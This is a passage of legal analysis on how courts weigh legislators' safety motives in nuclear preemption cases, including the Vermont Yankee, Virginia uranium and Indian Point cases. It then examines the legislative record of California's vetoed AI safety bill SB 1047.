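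Under the standard Vermont proposed, one plausible lawful reason would be enough to uphold the law, so the recordings alone could not defeat Vermont, however many references to safety they contained. They were decisive because Droney had already found the lawful reasons implausible. A state with a similar record and a convincing economic reason would have a much stronger case, and the opinion gives a later judge almost no help in deciding it.

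### Vermont's objections to the method

Vermont's main legal objection was that *Pacific Gas*, in which the Supreme Court accepted California's stated purpose, forbids this kind of inquiry. Droney replied that the Court had found that purpose in a committee report, which is legislative history, and had later said in *English* that *Pacific Gas* defined the preempted field partly by motive.

Both points are correct but weaker than they sound. Vermont noted that the Supreme Court, in a footnote to *English*, had left open whether the passage about purpose was part of the holding in *Pacific Gas*. The California committee report also contained much more about safety than the Court's quotations suggest. It discussed meltdowns, earthquakes and nuclear terrorism at length, and named "radiologic safety" as the first problem of nuclear power. The Court thus had evidence of a safety motive in the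 document it relied on, but still accepted California's account of its purpose.

Entergy argued that the Court had put aside the utilities' other evidence because it concerned different laws, not because it was the wrong kind of evidence. This fairly describes how the Court treated the ballot measure and the neighbouring provision, but it does not explain why the safety passages in the report counted for so little. The best explanation is probably that the report also gave a believable economic reason, and that the Court saw no point in going further when California could have stopped new plants on economic grounds anyway. Vermont could also argue that it could have acted on economic grounds, but it had trouble showing that its record gave a believable economic reason.

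Vermont also had support from a 2012 case about labour agreements in New York City, in which the Second Circuit said that preemption concerns "what legislation does, not why legislators voted for it". Entergy replied that purpose is irrelevant under the federal labour statute but central under the Atomic Energy Act. This distinction holds if Entergy read *Pacific Gas* correctly, which was the point in dispute.

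The State of Vermont also objected that, for Act 160, the trial judge had used remarks about safety from only five named legislators out of the 156 who voted. None of the five had sponsored the bill. Their remarks took up less than fifteen minutes of the recordings, and most came from two early hearings of one Senate committee. The last remark came eight days before the House replaced the text of the bill.

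Droney answered that these were "not merely isolated comments by a few legislators" but part of a pattern among the people who drafted the law and got it passed. This answer has some force, because members of the committee that writes a bill know more about its purpose than colleagues who vote for it on the floor. Speakers on Vermont's recordings also often went unidentified, so a count of named legislators is too low. But Droney did not explain how the pattern extended to the other members, especially in the House. He cited the rule that statements by a bill's floor manager are among the best evidence of what a legislature meant, but Act 160's floor manager in the Senate, Senator Gander, had told the whole chamber that the bill was not about nuclear safety.

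Vermont added that the record was full of gaps, including the unrecorded House debates. Droney replied that informal habits and a "decision to not document" the legislature's proceedings could not protect a law from scrutiny. If they could, a state might escape any inquiry into motive by not recording its debates. But Vermont's argument was narrower. It said that nobody could safely infer what a whole legislature thought from the surviving parts of the record, and it did not ask the court to assume that the missing debates were full of talk about renewable energy. The gap matters most for the House, which wrote the final text of Act 160.

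Finally, Vermont asked for the deference of rational basis review, under which a court upholds a law if it can think of any plausible reason for it, whether or not that reason motivated the legislators. Droney declined because he thought this test would keep courts from ever identifying a law's "true purpose" and would let states adopt the safety moratoria that *Pacific Gas* prohibits.

He was right to reject the weakest form of review. If a safety motive invalidates a law, courts cannot enforce that rule with a test that ignores real motives. But a court could have used an intermediate test, accepting the state's reason unless the challenger offered strong evidence that it was a pretence. That would have respected the Supreme Court's reluctance to search for motives without making its rule meaningless. Entergy might well have won under this test, at least on Act 74, where proof of the safety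 terms did not depend on anyone's recollection of a debate.

### Judge Carney's concurrence

Judge Carney joined the decision "reluctantly". She agreed that nobody could read the record and deny that the laws were grounded in safety concerns, but she doubted that Congress had meant such concerns to matter. She concluded that she could not dismiss the phrase "grounded in safety concerns" as a stray comment, even though it was not part of what *Pacific Gas* had held, because it expressed the opinion's main point and the Supreme Court had since stood by it.

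Carney proposed dividing state laws into two categories. The first contains laws that impose concrete safety requirements on a plant, such as a particular type of backup generator or a method of preventing leaks. She had no doubt that Congress meant to preempt these. The second contains laws that do not regulate radiological safety in their language or operation, such as a decision to permit a new plant or to refuse to let an old one continue when its licence expires. She put Acts 74 and 160 in the second category, except for the cask requirements that Act 74 took from the memorandum of understanding.

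She reasoned, as Blackmun had, that the Act does not require any state to have a nuclear plant. When the NRC reviewed Vermont Yankee's federal licence, it had said that state regulators and the owners would "ultimately decide" whether the plant kept running. The parties had not shown her any case in which the Supreme Court had used the Act to strike down a state statute or damages award. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court had even let a jury award punitive damages for injuries from radioactive contamination. She thought it "anomalous" that an expression of concern about safety could invalidate laws that were largely about procedure.

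The NRC's statement helps her less than it first seems to. The NRC said that states would decide based on the need for power "or other matters within the State's jurisdiction", but it did not say whether those matters include fear of an accident. Her argument from the text of the Act is stronger, because Congress barred states from regulating radiation hazards, and refusing to have a reactor would not usually be called regulating its hazards.

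Carney also thought it "impossible to divorce safety concerns" from any legislature's decision about nuclear power, because people who discuss a reactor near their homes will talk about accidents, and even a law with a purely economic aim will have some bearing on safety. If concern about safety invalidates a law, even when it is the primary concern, a state may be unable to legislate about nuclear energy at all. She added that the attention to safety had "regrettably" overshadowed Vermont's economic concerns, which the Act protects. The owner might sell its electricity across New England, but only Vermonters would bear the financial consequences if the owner failed to provide for the plant's closure.

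Her two categories have a great practical advantage because a judge can usually tell from a law's text whether it orders a plant to do something about radiation, without listening to 35 hours of hearings. The categories would also have let courts strike down the cask requirements while preserving the legislature's vote.

The weakness is that a state can use its power in the second category to produce rules in the first. Entergy accepted the cask requirements because it needed the legislature's permission to build. A state that may close a plant for safety reasons can always offer to keep it open in return for safety improvements, and a company with a billion-dollar reactor will often agree. Carney would hold the resulting terms preempted, as she did here. That works when someone writes the terms down and a company is willing to sue, but less well when the company makes the changes voluntarily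 because it expects a vote.

On balance, her reading seems closer than the majority's to what Congress wrote. She could not act on it because it is close to the view that Justice Blackmun took in 1983 and that seven justices declined to adopt. She said the decision seemed to invite "a reconsideration" of *Pacific Gas*, and that only the Supreme Court could undertake it.

### What the ruling does to public debate

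Carney also objected that if judges place decisive weight on motive, states have "an irresistible incentive" to hide their safety concerns. The National Conference of State Legislatures had supported Vermont's appeal and, according to the State of Vermont, warned that Murtha's method would create serious difficulties for legislatures and courts.

The ruling makes the incentive worse in one respect. Droney also counted attempts at concealment as evidence, so a legislator gains little by choosing careful words in a recorded hearing and is safer having the discussion elsewhere. Volz gave his advice about preemption in public, where citizens could hear their senators ask what they were allowed to consider. If a lawyer had given the same advice in a private office, Entergy could not have quoted it.

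Using legislators' statements as evidence of a safety motive harms open government. Citizens have an interest in knowing why their representatives want to close a power station, but the legislators who spoke most honestly did the most harm to their own law. Droney said that he did not question the sincerity of Vermonters who feared the plant, and suggested that they take their concerns to the NRC, which holds hearings and whose licensing decisions can be appealed in federal court. The NRC process gives residents a place to raise their concerns, but it does not help a legislator who must explain a vote to constituents.

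Ignoring the recordings would also create a problem. Legislators could say in public that they were closing a reactor because it was dangerous but cite wind farms in the text of the law, and a federal court would have to accept the text. Carney's approach avoids both problems, because a state that may lawfully act on its fear of an accident has no reason to hide it.

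## Motive evidence after the Virginia uranium decision

Judge Carney wrote in 2013 that only the Supreme Court could reconsider *Pacific Gas*. The Court had the chance in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), a case about Virginia's ban on uranium mining. The state won, but the justices split into three groups of three, and no opinion on the use of motive had a majority.

### Virginia's mining ban

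The largest known uranium deposit in the United States, about 119 million pounds of ore, lies under Coles Hill in Virginia. After a company began leasing the mineral rights, the state legislature ordered a study, and in 1982 it banned uranium mining for a year. In 1983 it extended the ban pending a law that would create a permit system, and it still had not passed one when the case reached the Supreme Court.

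After miners dig up uranium ore, a mill crushes it and extracts the uranium with chemicals. This leaves tailings, a sandy radioactive waste that has to be stored, usually near the mine. The NRC regulates milling and tailings everywhere, but on private land its authority begins only after the ore has left the ground, so it does not regulate conventional mining there.

Virginia Uranium, the company that wanted to dig the mine, argued that the state was really worried about radiation hazards from the mill and the tailings. It said the state had banned mining, the step before milling, because Virginia could not regulate those hazards itself without an agreement with the NRC. The 1982 law gave this argument some support, since its stated purpose included ensuring that "uranium mining and milling" would be subject to rules protecting public health and safety. Vermont's legislators, by contrast,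 had removed the word "safety" from their bill.

No court examined what Virginia's legislators had said. Virginia had asked for the case to be dismissed at the outset, when a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. It therefore accepted, for the sake of argument, that it had banned mining because of milling and tailings, but said it could show other reasons if the case went further. The U.S. Supreme Court thus had to decide whether such a motive would matter, but not how anyone could prove it.

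### The lead opinion

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, started with the 1959 savings clause, which preserves state authority to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". The company read the clause as forbidding any state law passed to protect against radiation hazards. Gorsuch replied that this reading would require deleting thirteen words from the clause and adding two. He added that it would probably leave nobody able to regulate radiation at a private uranium mine, since the NRC has no authority there either.

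In his view, the clause covers only the activities that its own section of the Act discusses. The NRC cannot give states authority over the most sensitive of these, which are listed in 42 U.S.C. 2021(c) and include building and operating reactors and disposing of certain radioactive materials. A court may ask about the purpose of a state law that regulates one of these sensitive activities. Mining is not among them, so Virginia's purpose was irrelevant.

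Gorsuch admitted that *Pacific Gas* was hard to reconcile with this reading. In 1983 the Court had seemed to accept that California was deciding whether to have new plants, while the federal regulator's authority concerned how to build and run them. If so, California was not regulating a listed activity, and the Act gave the Court no reason to ask about the state's purpose. Gorsuch suggested that the Court had asked anyway because the moratorium came so close to a core federal power. He thought the decision might have "made more of state legislative purposes" than the Act allows, but he did not propose overruling it and only refused to extend it to mining.

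Gorsuch then gave broader reasons against routinely examining state legislators' motives. He wrote that the Court usually decides field preemption cases by looking at "what the State did, not why it did it". If federal judges regularly searched for motives, he argued, legislators would debate less openly and resort to "secrecy and subterfuge", and companies would want to question legislators and governors under oath. If two states passed identical laws, one might lose its law only because a judge took a worse view of its intentions.

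He also asked how a court was supposed to determine a legislature's motive. A legislator might have a forbidden reason for supporting a bill but would have voted for it anyway. Nobody has said what proportion of a legislature must share the reason before a court can attribute it to the whole body, and state legislative records are often incomplete.

The Vermont case supports most of these concerns. Judge Droney avoided the questions about votes and proportions by holding that the record would meet any standard. The Vermont House's debates were never recorded. Carney had already raised the concern about secrecy. The concern about cross-examining legislators seems less serious, since the Vermont judges found most of what they needed in the recordings.

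### The other two opinions

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed that Virginia could keep its ban. She wrote that Congress had left private mining to the states, so a state could regulate it for any reason. She did not join Gorsuch's discussion of motive because she thought it went "well beyond the confines of this case."

Ginsburg wrote that it might sometimes be proper to ask why a state had passed a law. She found it "unsurprising" that the Court had done so in *Pacific Gas*, because the NRC closely regulates the construction of reactors. She said that if the Act preempts any laws because of their purpose, it preempts only those that govern work needing a federal licence and that a state passed because it feared radiation from that work. She also noted, as Carney had, that the Supreme Court had upheld the state law in each of its main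 cases on the subject.

Chief Justice John Roberts, joined in dissent by Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito, complained that Gorsuch had refuted an argument nobody had made. Everyone agreed that a state could regulate the safety of mining. They disagreed over whether it could use that power to control milling and tailings, which it could not regulate directly. Roberts thought *Pacific Gas* plainly barred this. Because Virginia had not yet offered any other reason for its ban, he would have let the suit continue.

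Roberts argued that asking about a law's purpose is most useful when the law does not mention the forbidden subject. Without that inquiry, a state could use its control over roads, policing or company law to block nuclear development, as long as it was not "boneheaded enough" to write its real purpose into the statute. He gave Utah's laws against the Skull Valley waste site as an example and said that neither of the other opinions had an answer to such cases. Alongside the Utah example, he cited the Second Circuit's Vermont decision with approval.

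Roberts probably reads *Pacific Gas* more accurately, since the Court did examine the purpose behind a law on a subject that states control, but Gorsuch has the better reading of the savings clause, which by its terms limits only its own section.

### Counting the votes on motive

Six justices held that Virginia's motive was irrelevant to a law about mining. Only three of them endorsed the general argument against examining legislators' motives, and the other three decided the appeal without it. The three dissenters would have considered motive even for a mining law.

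For a law about building or running a reactor, however, six justices (Ginsburg's group and the dissenters) treated an inquiry into purpose as legitimate. Gorsuch's group conceded that such a law "risks being subjected to an inquiry into its purposes". No justice adopted Justice Blackmun's view that a state may refuse a nuclear plant for any reason it likes.

SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* reported that the decision gave no clear answer on the proper role of legislative purpose. That is true of preemption in general, but the answer for reactors is fairly clear. That answer may not last, since Ginsburg and Breyer have left the Court.

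### What was left of the Vermont decision

Entergy evidently thought it had something at stake in the case, since two of its companies filed a brief on 26 July 2018, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 16-1275*. Justia's *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) also lists a filing from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which had supported Vermont's appeal. Virginia cited the Vermont decision in its *Supplemental Brief of Respondent* (2018), where it argued that its own case raised no issue of general or urgent importance.

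A Second Circuit decision binds the federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont until the Supreme Court or the Second Circuit overturns it. *Virginia Uranium* did not expressly overturn *Entergy*. When no opinion has five votes, lower courts generally follow the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds. That is roughly Ginsburg's position here, which still allows a court to ask about motive when a state law concerns something the NRC licenses.

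Act 160 easily meets that description because it determined whether a federally licensed reactor could keep running, and "operation" is one of the activities Congress listed. A judge could object that Vermont had decided only whether the plant would run, not how. But the same was true of California's moratorium, and both Ginsburg and Gorsuch accepted that the Court had asked about purpose in that case.

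*Unstable Elements* (Rassenfoss 2020), a student note in Ecology Law Quarterly, called the Vermont ruling "significantly less tenable" after *Virginia Uranium*. Her detailed analysis is more cautious. She counted six justices who would still apply the purpose test to core federal activities, including licensing, and expected most courts to follow them. A case like Vermont's would then depend on its facts, as it did before. Her stronger statement fits laws on subjects further from the NRC's work, such as Utah's rule on shareholder liability.

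The Vermont decision therefore seems to have survived with a narrower scope. Courts no longer examine the motive behind a state law on a subject outside federal nuclear regulation, even if its backers openly say they fear radiation. They can still use Droney's method for laws about plants and their waste.

### New York's law on the Hudson River

New York tested that method in 2023. Indian Point, a nuclear plant at Buchanan on the Hudson River, closed its last reactor in 2021. Its new owner, Holtec, is dismantling the plant and must dispose of water containing tritium, which it has no practical way to remove. The plant had released millions of gallons of such water into the river while running. Holtec planned to release more, with an estimated radiation exposure of about a thousandth of the federal limit.

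On 24 February 2023 State Senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill headed "Prohibition against radiological pollution". It would have banned anyone from discharging radioactive material into any of the state's waters. In his supporting memorandum, Harckham said that the river supplied drinking water to more than 100,000 people and that exposure posed "not only a possible health risk, but also a serious economic risk". Five days later he said in a press release that Holtec's plans had "galvanized" the bill.

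In May, Harckham and Assembly Member Dana Levenberg introduced identical new bills, which became the law. The new version covered only the Hudson and only discharges from decommissioning. The supporting memoranda no longer mentioned health risks and cited property values and economic development. According to the law's findings, riverside communities fear for local property values, the closed plant no longer brings them economic benefits to offset the harm, and Holtec has other ways to manage the waste. The ban applies only "to the extent not subject to preemption by federal law". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 18 August 2023.

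The sponsors kept to these reasons in debate. Harckham told the Senate that the bill was "not about the health" and conceded that federal law preempted the state on health impacts. He said he had based the bill on the savings clause and *Pacific Gas*. Levenberg told the Assembly that the bill "specifically has to do with the economic impacts of the discharge".

They also said the economic harm would come from public fear. Harckham said that news of 1.5 million gallons of tritiated water "causes panic". The argument in the Assembly was that tourism and property values depend on what people believe might happen to them if they swim or boat in the river.

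### Holtec's challenge

Holtec sued in April 2024 and won on 24 September 2025. In *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, Judge Kenneth Karas (2025) adopted a two-part test from *Williams v. BHI Energy*, a 2023 decision by a federal court in Minnesota. Under the first part, the Act preempts a state law on a core activity if the state passed it to address nuclear safety. Under the second part, which comes from *English*, the Act preempts any state law that has a "direct and substantial effect" on operators' decisions about radiological safety, whatever the law's subject or purpose.

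Karas first had to decide whether the ban affected a core activity. Holtec had dropped the argument that dismantling a plant is part of operating it, and the judge was satisfied that the Hudson is not an "ocean or sea". But Congress had also listed the disposal of nuclear material that requires an NRC licence, and Holtec's water fell into that group, so he could consider the ban's purpose.

New York argued that Karas should look no further than the law's findings. He disagreed, quoting Droney's statement that courts "do not blindly accept the articulated purpose" of a state law. Karas saw "some tension" between the Vermont decision and *Virginia Uranium* but resolved it by applying the narrowest holding of *Virginia Uranium*, which lets courts consider legislative history when a core activity is involved.

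He then read the history more cautiously than Droney had. New York had produced no committee report, so he relied mainly on the sponsors' statements in debate and gave little weight to transcripts of public hearings. He refused to consider the February bill. He cited the Supreme Court's refusal in 1983 to let Proposition 15 "taint" California's moratorium, as well as warnings against drawing conclusions from failed proposals.

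This is the weakest part of his reasoning on motive. Some of the warnings he quoted are about what happens after a legislature passes a law. The February bill came three months before the final version, had the same Senate sponsor and responded to the same plan. The health argument then disappeared from the supporting memorandum. In Vermont, both courts treated the removal of safety language from drafts as evidence against the state.

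Holtec argued that every economic reason in the debates depended on fear of radiation. Karas accepted that the economic reasons and the fear were closely related but did not think this "poison[ed]" the sponsors' motives. He wrote that New York had tried to "thread a needle" that it believed *Pacific Gas* had left for it, whereas Vermont had used other reasons to mask a concern about safety. He called the question "a close call" and could not conclude that the legislature's primary purpose was forbidden.

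Vermont senators said on tape that their bill was about safety, while New York's sponsors repeatedly said theirs was not. The records differ partly because New York's sponsors had learned what to say; Harckham cited *Pacific Gas* in debate. A legislature that knows the law well enough to give only economic reasons in public will do better under this approach than one that openly asks about safety.

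Judge Murtha counted it against Vermont that legislators wanted to act on their constituents' fear of the plant, while Karas accepted constituents' fear as the source of a lawful economic concern. Karas's view is defensible, because a house near the river may lose value whether or not the water is dangerous. It is also very generous to states, since they could defend almost any safety law as a way to prevent economic damage from public fear.

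### Why New York still lost

New York lost on the second part of the test. The law barred a disposal method that federal rules allow, so Holtec would have to investigate other methods, choose one and make sure it complied with NRC rules. The options mentioned in the case included letting the water evaporate, storing it in vented tanks, and mixing it with clay and shipping it away by truck or train. New York said all of them were safe. Karas answered that the issue was whether the law affected Holtec's decisions about radiological safety, not whether it made anyone less safe. He did not reach Holtec's separate claim of conflict preemption.

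The judge considered the motive evidence at length, but it therefore did not affect the outcome. If his view of effect is right, such evidence will seldom matter for laws about radioactive waste, because a state that bans a federally accepted method of disposal always forces the operator to choose another, and the law is then preempted whatever the state's reasons. That leaves little for the savings clause to protect in such cases, which gives New York a reasonable argument on appeal.

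The effects test could not have replaced motive so easily in Vermont. Act 74's cask requirements would probably have been preempted under it, because they dealt directly with how Entergy stored its fuel. But Act 160 did not tell the company how to handle radiation. If the power to refuse a plant were enough of an effect to preempt a law, it is hard to see how California's moratorium could have survived, whatever its purpose. A challenger still needs evidence of motive against laws that only close a plant or keep one from opening.

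New York asked the Second Circuit to overturn the ruling (Goldberg, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*, October 2025). The case was still awaiting oral argument in late June 2026 (Engineering News-Record, *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*). Holtec has had less success so far in Massachusetts, where state officials blocked similar discharges from the closed Pilgrim plant. The plant's owner lost an appeal there (Barnes, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*, September 2026).

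The Second Circuit could uphold Karas's ruling based on the law's effect alone, without addressing motive. If it disagrees with him about the effect, it may have to decide whether New York's sponsors had a forbidden purpose, and how much of its Vermont decision is still good law after *Virginia Uranium*.

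## California's vetoed SB 1047 and its record

California's SB 1047 had the word "safe" in its title, whereas New York's sponsors gave only economic reasons for their river law, which they wrote with *Pacific Gas* in mind. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

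### What the bill would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Wiener said the largest models of the time had probably used about a tenth of that computing power. A company that retrained someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but not the dollar amounts.

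The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

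Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down the model and any copies the developer controlled. The developer would also have needed a written safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. It would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for information such as trade secrets.

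Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test it, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. SB 1047 went well beyond disclosure by banning release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a model acting without a user's request, to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

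SB 1047 would have let the attorney general sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and issued injunctions. But a developer would not have been liable merely because its model contributed to a disaster. Its main duty was to take "reasonable care", and a court would have considered, among other things, how its protocol compared with those of similar companies.

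### How amendments changed the bill

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the version of the bill heard on 2 April would have required developers to decide before training a model whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. Developers that ruled them out would have had to certify this under penalty of perjury. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that nobody can test a model before it exists. Staff answered that developers unable to rule out dangerous capabilities could still train the model if they took precautions first.

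CalChamber's objection eventually prevailed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared by staff for a hearing on 18 June, set out amendments that removed the procedure, so that every developer of a covered model would have the same duties. The amendments also required outside audits from 2028 and excluded modified copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty. Programmers who share their models freely had worried about the duty covering those copies.

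In August the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee with amendments that THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant. The final version required developers to take reasonable care, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. It replaced the certificate under penalty of perjury with an ordinary signed statement. It also dropped a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division, and left a nine-member board to approve regulations. Annual audits would start two years earlier, but developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

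The final text also dropped rules requiring developers and cloud companies to publish their prices and treat customers fairly. Most of the late changes made the bill easier on the industry, and none disguised its purpose.

### The purposes on record

The findings at the start of a bill are the best evidence of its stated purpose, because both houses vote for them. In SB 1047's findings, the legislature praised California's AI industry and the technology's promise for medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. It then warned that AI without proper human control might create "novel threats to public safety and security", including weapons of mass destruction. The last finding gave the state the tasks of avoiding the most severe risks and making computing power available to academics and start-ups. Another section would have required courts to interpret the bill liberally to achieve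 its purposes.

Committee staff were blunter, writing in April that the bill was meant to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms". The June analysis opened with a public letter in which AI company employees warned of a loss of control that might end in human extinction. Staff called the amended bill "a strong framework for effective oversight" in the face of that danger. Legislators do not vote on these analyses, but they have them at the hearing, so the analyses are better evidence of motive than one member's remark.

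The bill's clearest aim besides safety was to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if a later budget funded them, and in the April version the cluster's work included research into the safe deployment of large models. The bill also had pricing rules to promote competition, until they were removed.

Whistleblower protection is harder to count as a separate purpose, because it was mainly a way to find out about dangers. The bill would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a violation, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. Senate staff called the developers' duty to proceed with caution the bill's "central focus", and a court looking for a primary purpose would surely have agreed.

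### The author, the sponsors and their opponents

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside group that backs it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. However, FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists a coauthor, Senator Stern, under "Sponsors".

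The difference matters because federal judges often give weight to a sponsor's explanation of a bill, and by "sponsor" they mean a legislator. The people who wrote the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's letter were not legislators and had no vote on the bill.

Wiener spoke openly about safety. In the April analysis, staff quoted him as saying that developers must take "basic precautions against serious risks to public safety and national security". He said that California had "an indispensable role to play" because joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt. He defended the checks on cloud customers as protection against "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". His formal author's statement, which staff reproduced in both analyses, was milder, beginning with the benefits of AI and ending with CalCompute.

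Wiener also spoke outside the legislature. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quoted his remark to another news site, "Let's not wait for something bad to happen." TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported his complaint that large companies were making decisions that affected "the safety and welfare of the public", but he made that comment after the veto, so it could not have influenced anyone's vote on the bill.

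The sponsors had different aims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote that without clear rules, the safety of Californians "could be imperiled" and national security could be seriously harmed. In its letter, Economic Security California Action complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud computing and large models that smaller companies needed, and it praised the bill's pricing rules. After the legislature dropped those rules, the letter was no longer relevant to anything in the bill except perhaps CalCompute, so a judge would be mistaken to use it as evidence of the final bill's purpose.

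Opponents mostly disputed the danger or the remedy. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote in the spring that the bill made developers "engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". Senate staff replied by quoting Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who supported the bill. CalChamber and its allies argued that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger, since a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Courts should be careful with opponents' accounts of a bill's aims, which opponents have a reason to exaggerate, but in this case the bill's backers agreed with them that its purpose was safety. CalChamber (2024) welcomed the veto but still said that "efforts to promote AI safety are critical".

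### Federal law in the analyses

Neither the April nor the June analysis discusses whether federal law might preempt the bill. When opponents brought up the federal government, they gave policy reasons for California to wait rather than claiming it lacked the power to act. In April CalChamber argued that federal authorities were already dealing with AI safety, and its coalition warned the Senate committee of a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations". CalChamber reported that in August the ranking member of the US House science committee wrote to oppose the bill. In 2024 Congress had not reserved the safety of AI models to the federal government.

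Senate staff thought the federal comparison helped the bill. They pointed out that the bill's computing threshold matched the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and that leading companies had promised the White House they would take similar precautions.

In these two analyses, staff proposed many wording changes, but none to avoid preemption. In April they borrowed part of a federal agency's definition of AI for consistency. In June they noticed that requiring developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model might only oblige them to try not to release it, and the amendments substituted a plain prohibition. Vermont's committees, by contrast, had removed the word "safety".

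The June analysis came closest to a question of federal law in its discussion of the exemption for publicly available information. Staff thought the exemption would give AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. They considered this a flaw, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

The final text of SB 1047 said that the new rules would not apply to the extent that they were "preempted by federal law", and it excused developers where the main duties strictly conflicted with a federal contract. The preemption clause, like the one in New York's river law, would have changed little, because federal law prevails anyway. It would be unfair to treat such a routine precaution as evidence that legislators knew they were doing something forbidden.

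### How complete the record is, and what counts

California keeps a fuller record than Vermont did. Under Proposition 54, which voters approved in 2016, the legislature must post video of its public proceedings within 24 hours and keep it online for at least 20 years. CalMatters, a news organisation, publishes transcripts of floor sessions divided by speaker. A lawyer looking for legislators' statements would therefore start with the video and transcripts. The official journals are less useful. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 22 August, the day of the last amendments, records votes and proceedings but does not transcribe what members said.

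The public record may not show why the Assembly Appropriations Committee wanted a change to SB 1047, though anyone can compare the texts before and after. The committee had put the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it decides together, usually without testimony or much explanation. The votes don't show legislators' reasons either. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted it by 30 to 9 the next day.

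In *California Teachers Assn v. San Diego Community College District* (1981), the California Supreme Court said that it does not consider an individual legislator's motives or understanding when it interprets a statute, even if that legislator wrote the bill. The court made an exception for a legislator's statement that recounts the discussions that led to an amendment rather than giving a personal opinion.

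A state appeals court specified which documents count as legislative history in *Kaufman & Broad Communities v. Performance Plastering* (2005). Committee analyses count, as do statements by supporters and opponents that reached the legislature as a whole, but private letters to individual legislators and press releases from a bill's author do not.

Under these rules, the two committee analyses are the strongest evidence in SB 1047's record after the findings. Wiener's explanations in them deserve more weight than his remarks to reporters because his colleagues could read them before voting. The sponsors' letters matter mainly where staff passed their arguments on to members.

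These rules, however, are for interpreting state laws. A federal judge deciding whether a state acted for a forbidden purpose is answering a question of federal law and need not follow them. The Second Circuit used remarks by individual Vermont legislators and even by witnesses. Wiener's statements could therefore carry more weight in a federal preemption case than in a California court interpreting the same law.

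### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) accepted the bill's aim but rejected its method. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a risky setting.

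Newsom disagreed with people who thought that California had no role in regulating the technology's "potential national security implications". He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did not say that federal law was an obstacle.

Although a veto message is good evidence of why a bill failed, it is poor evidence of what the legislators who passed it wanted. Newsom's message is most useful as evidence about the next attempt, because in it he told the legislature that he shared its concern about safety and would work with it on another bill. The legislature did not override the veto. An override would have required two-thirds of each house, and the bill had passed the Assembly with 48 votes, six short of that threshold.

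### Can a failed bill count against a later law?

Because SB 1047 was vetoed, there is no state law for federal law to preempt. Its record could matter in a preemption case only as evidence about a later law, and the obvious candidate is SB 53, which Wiener carried in 2025.

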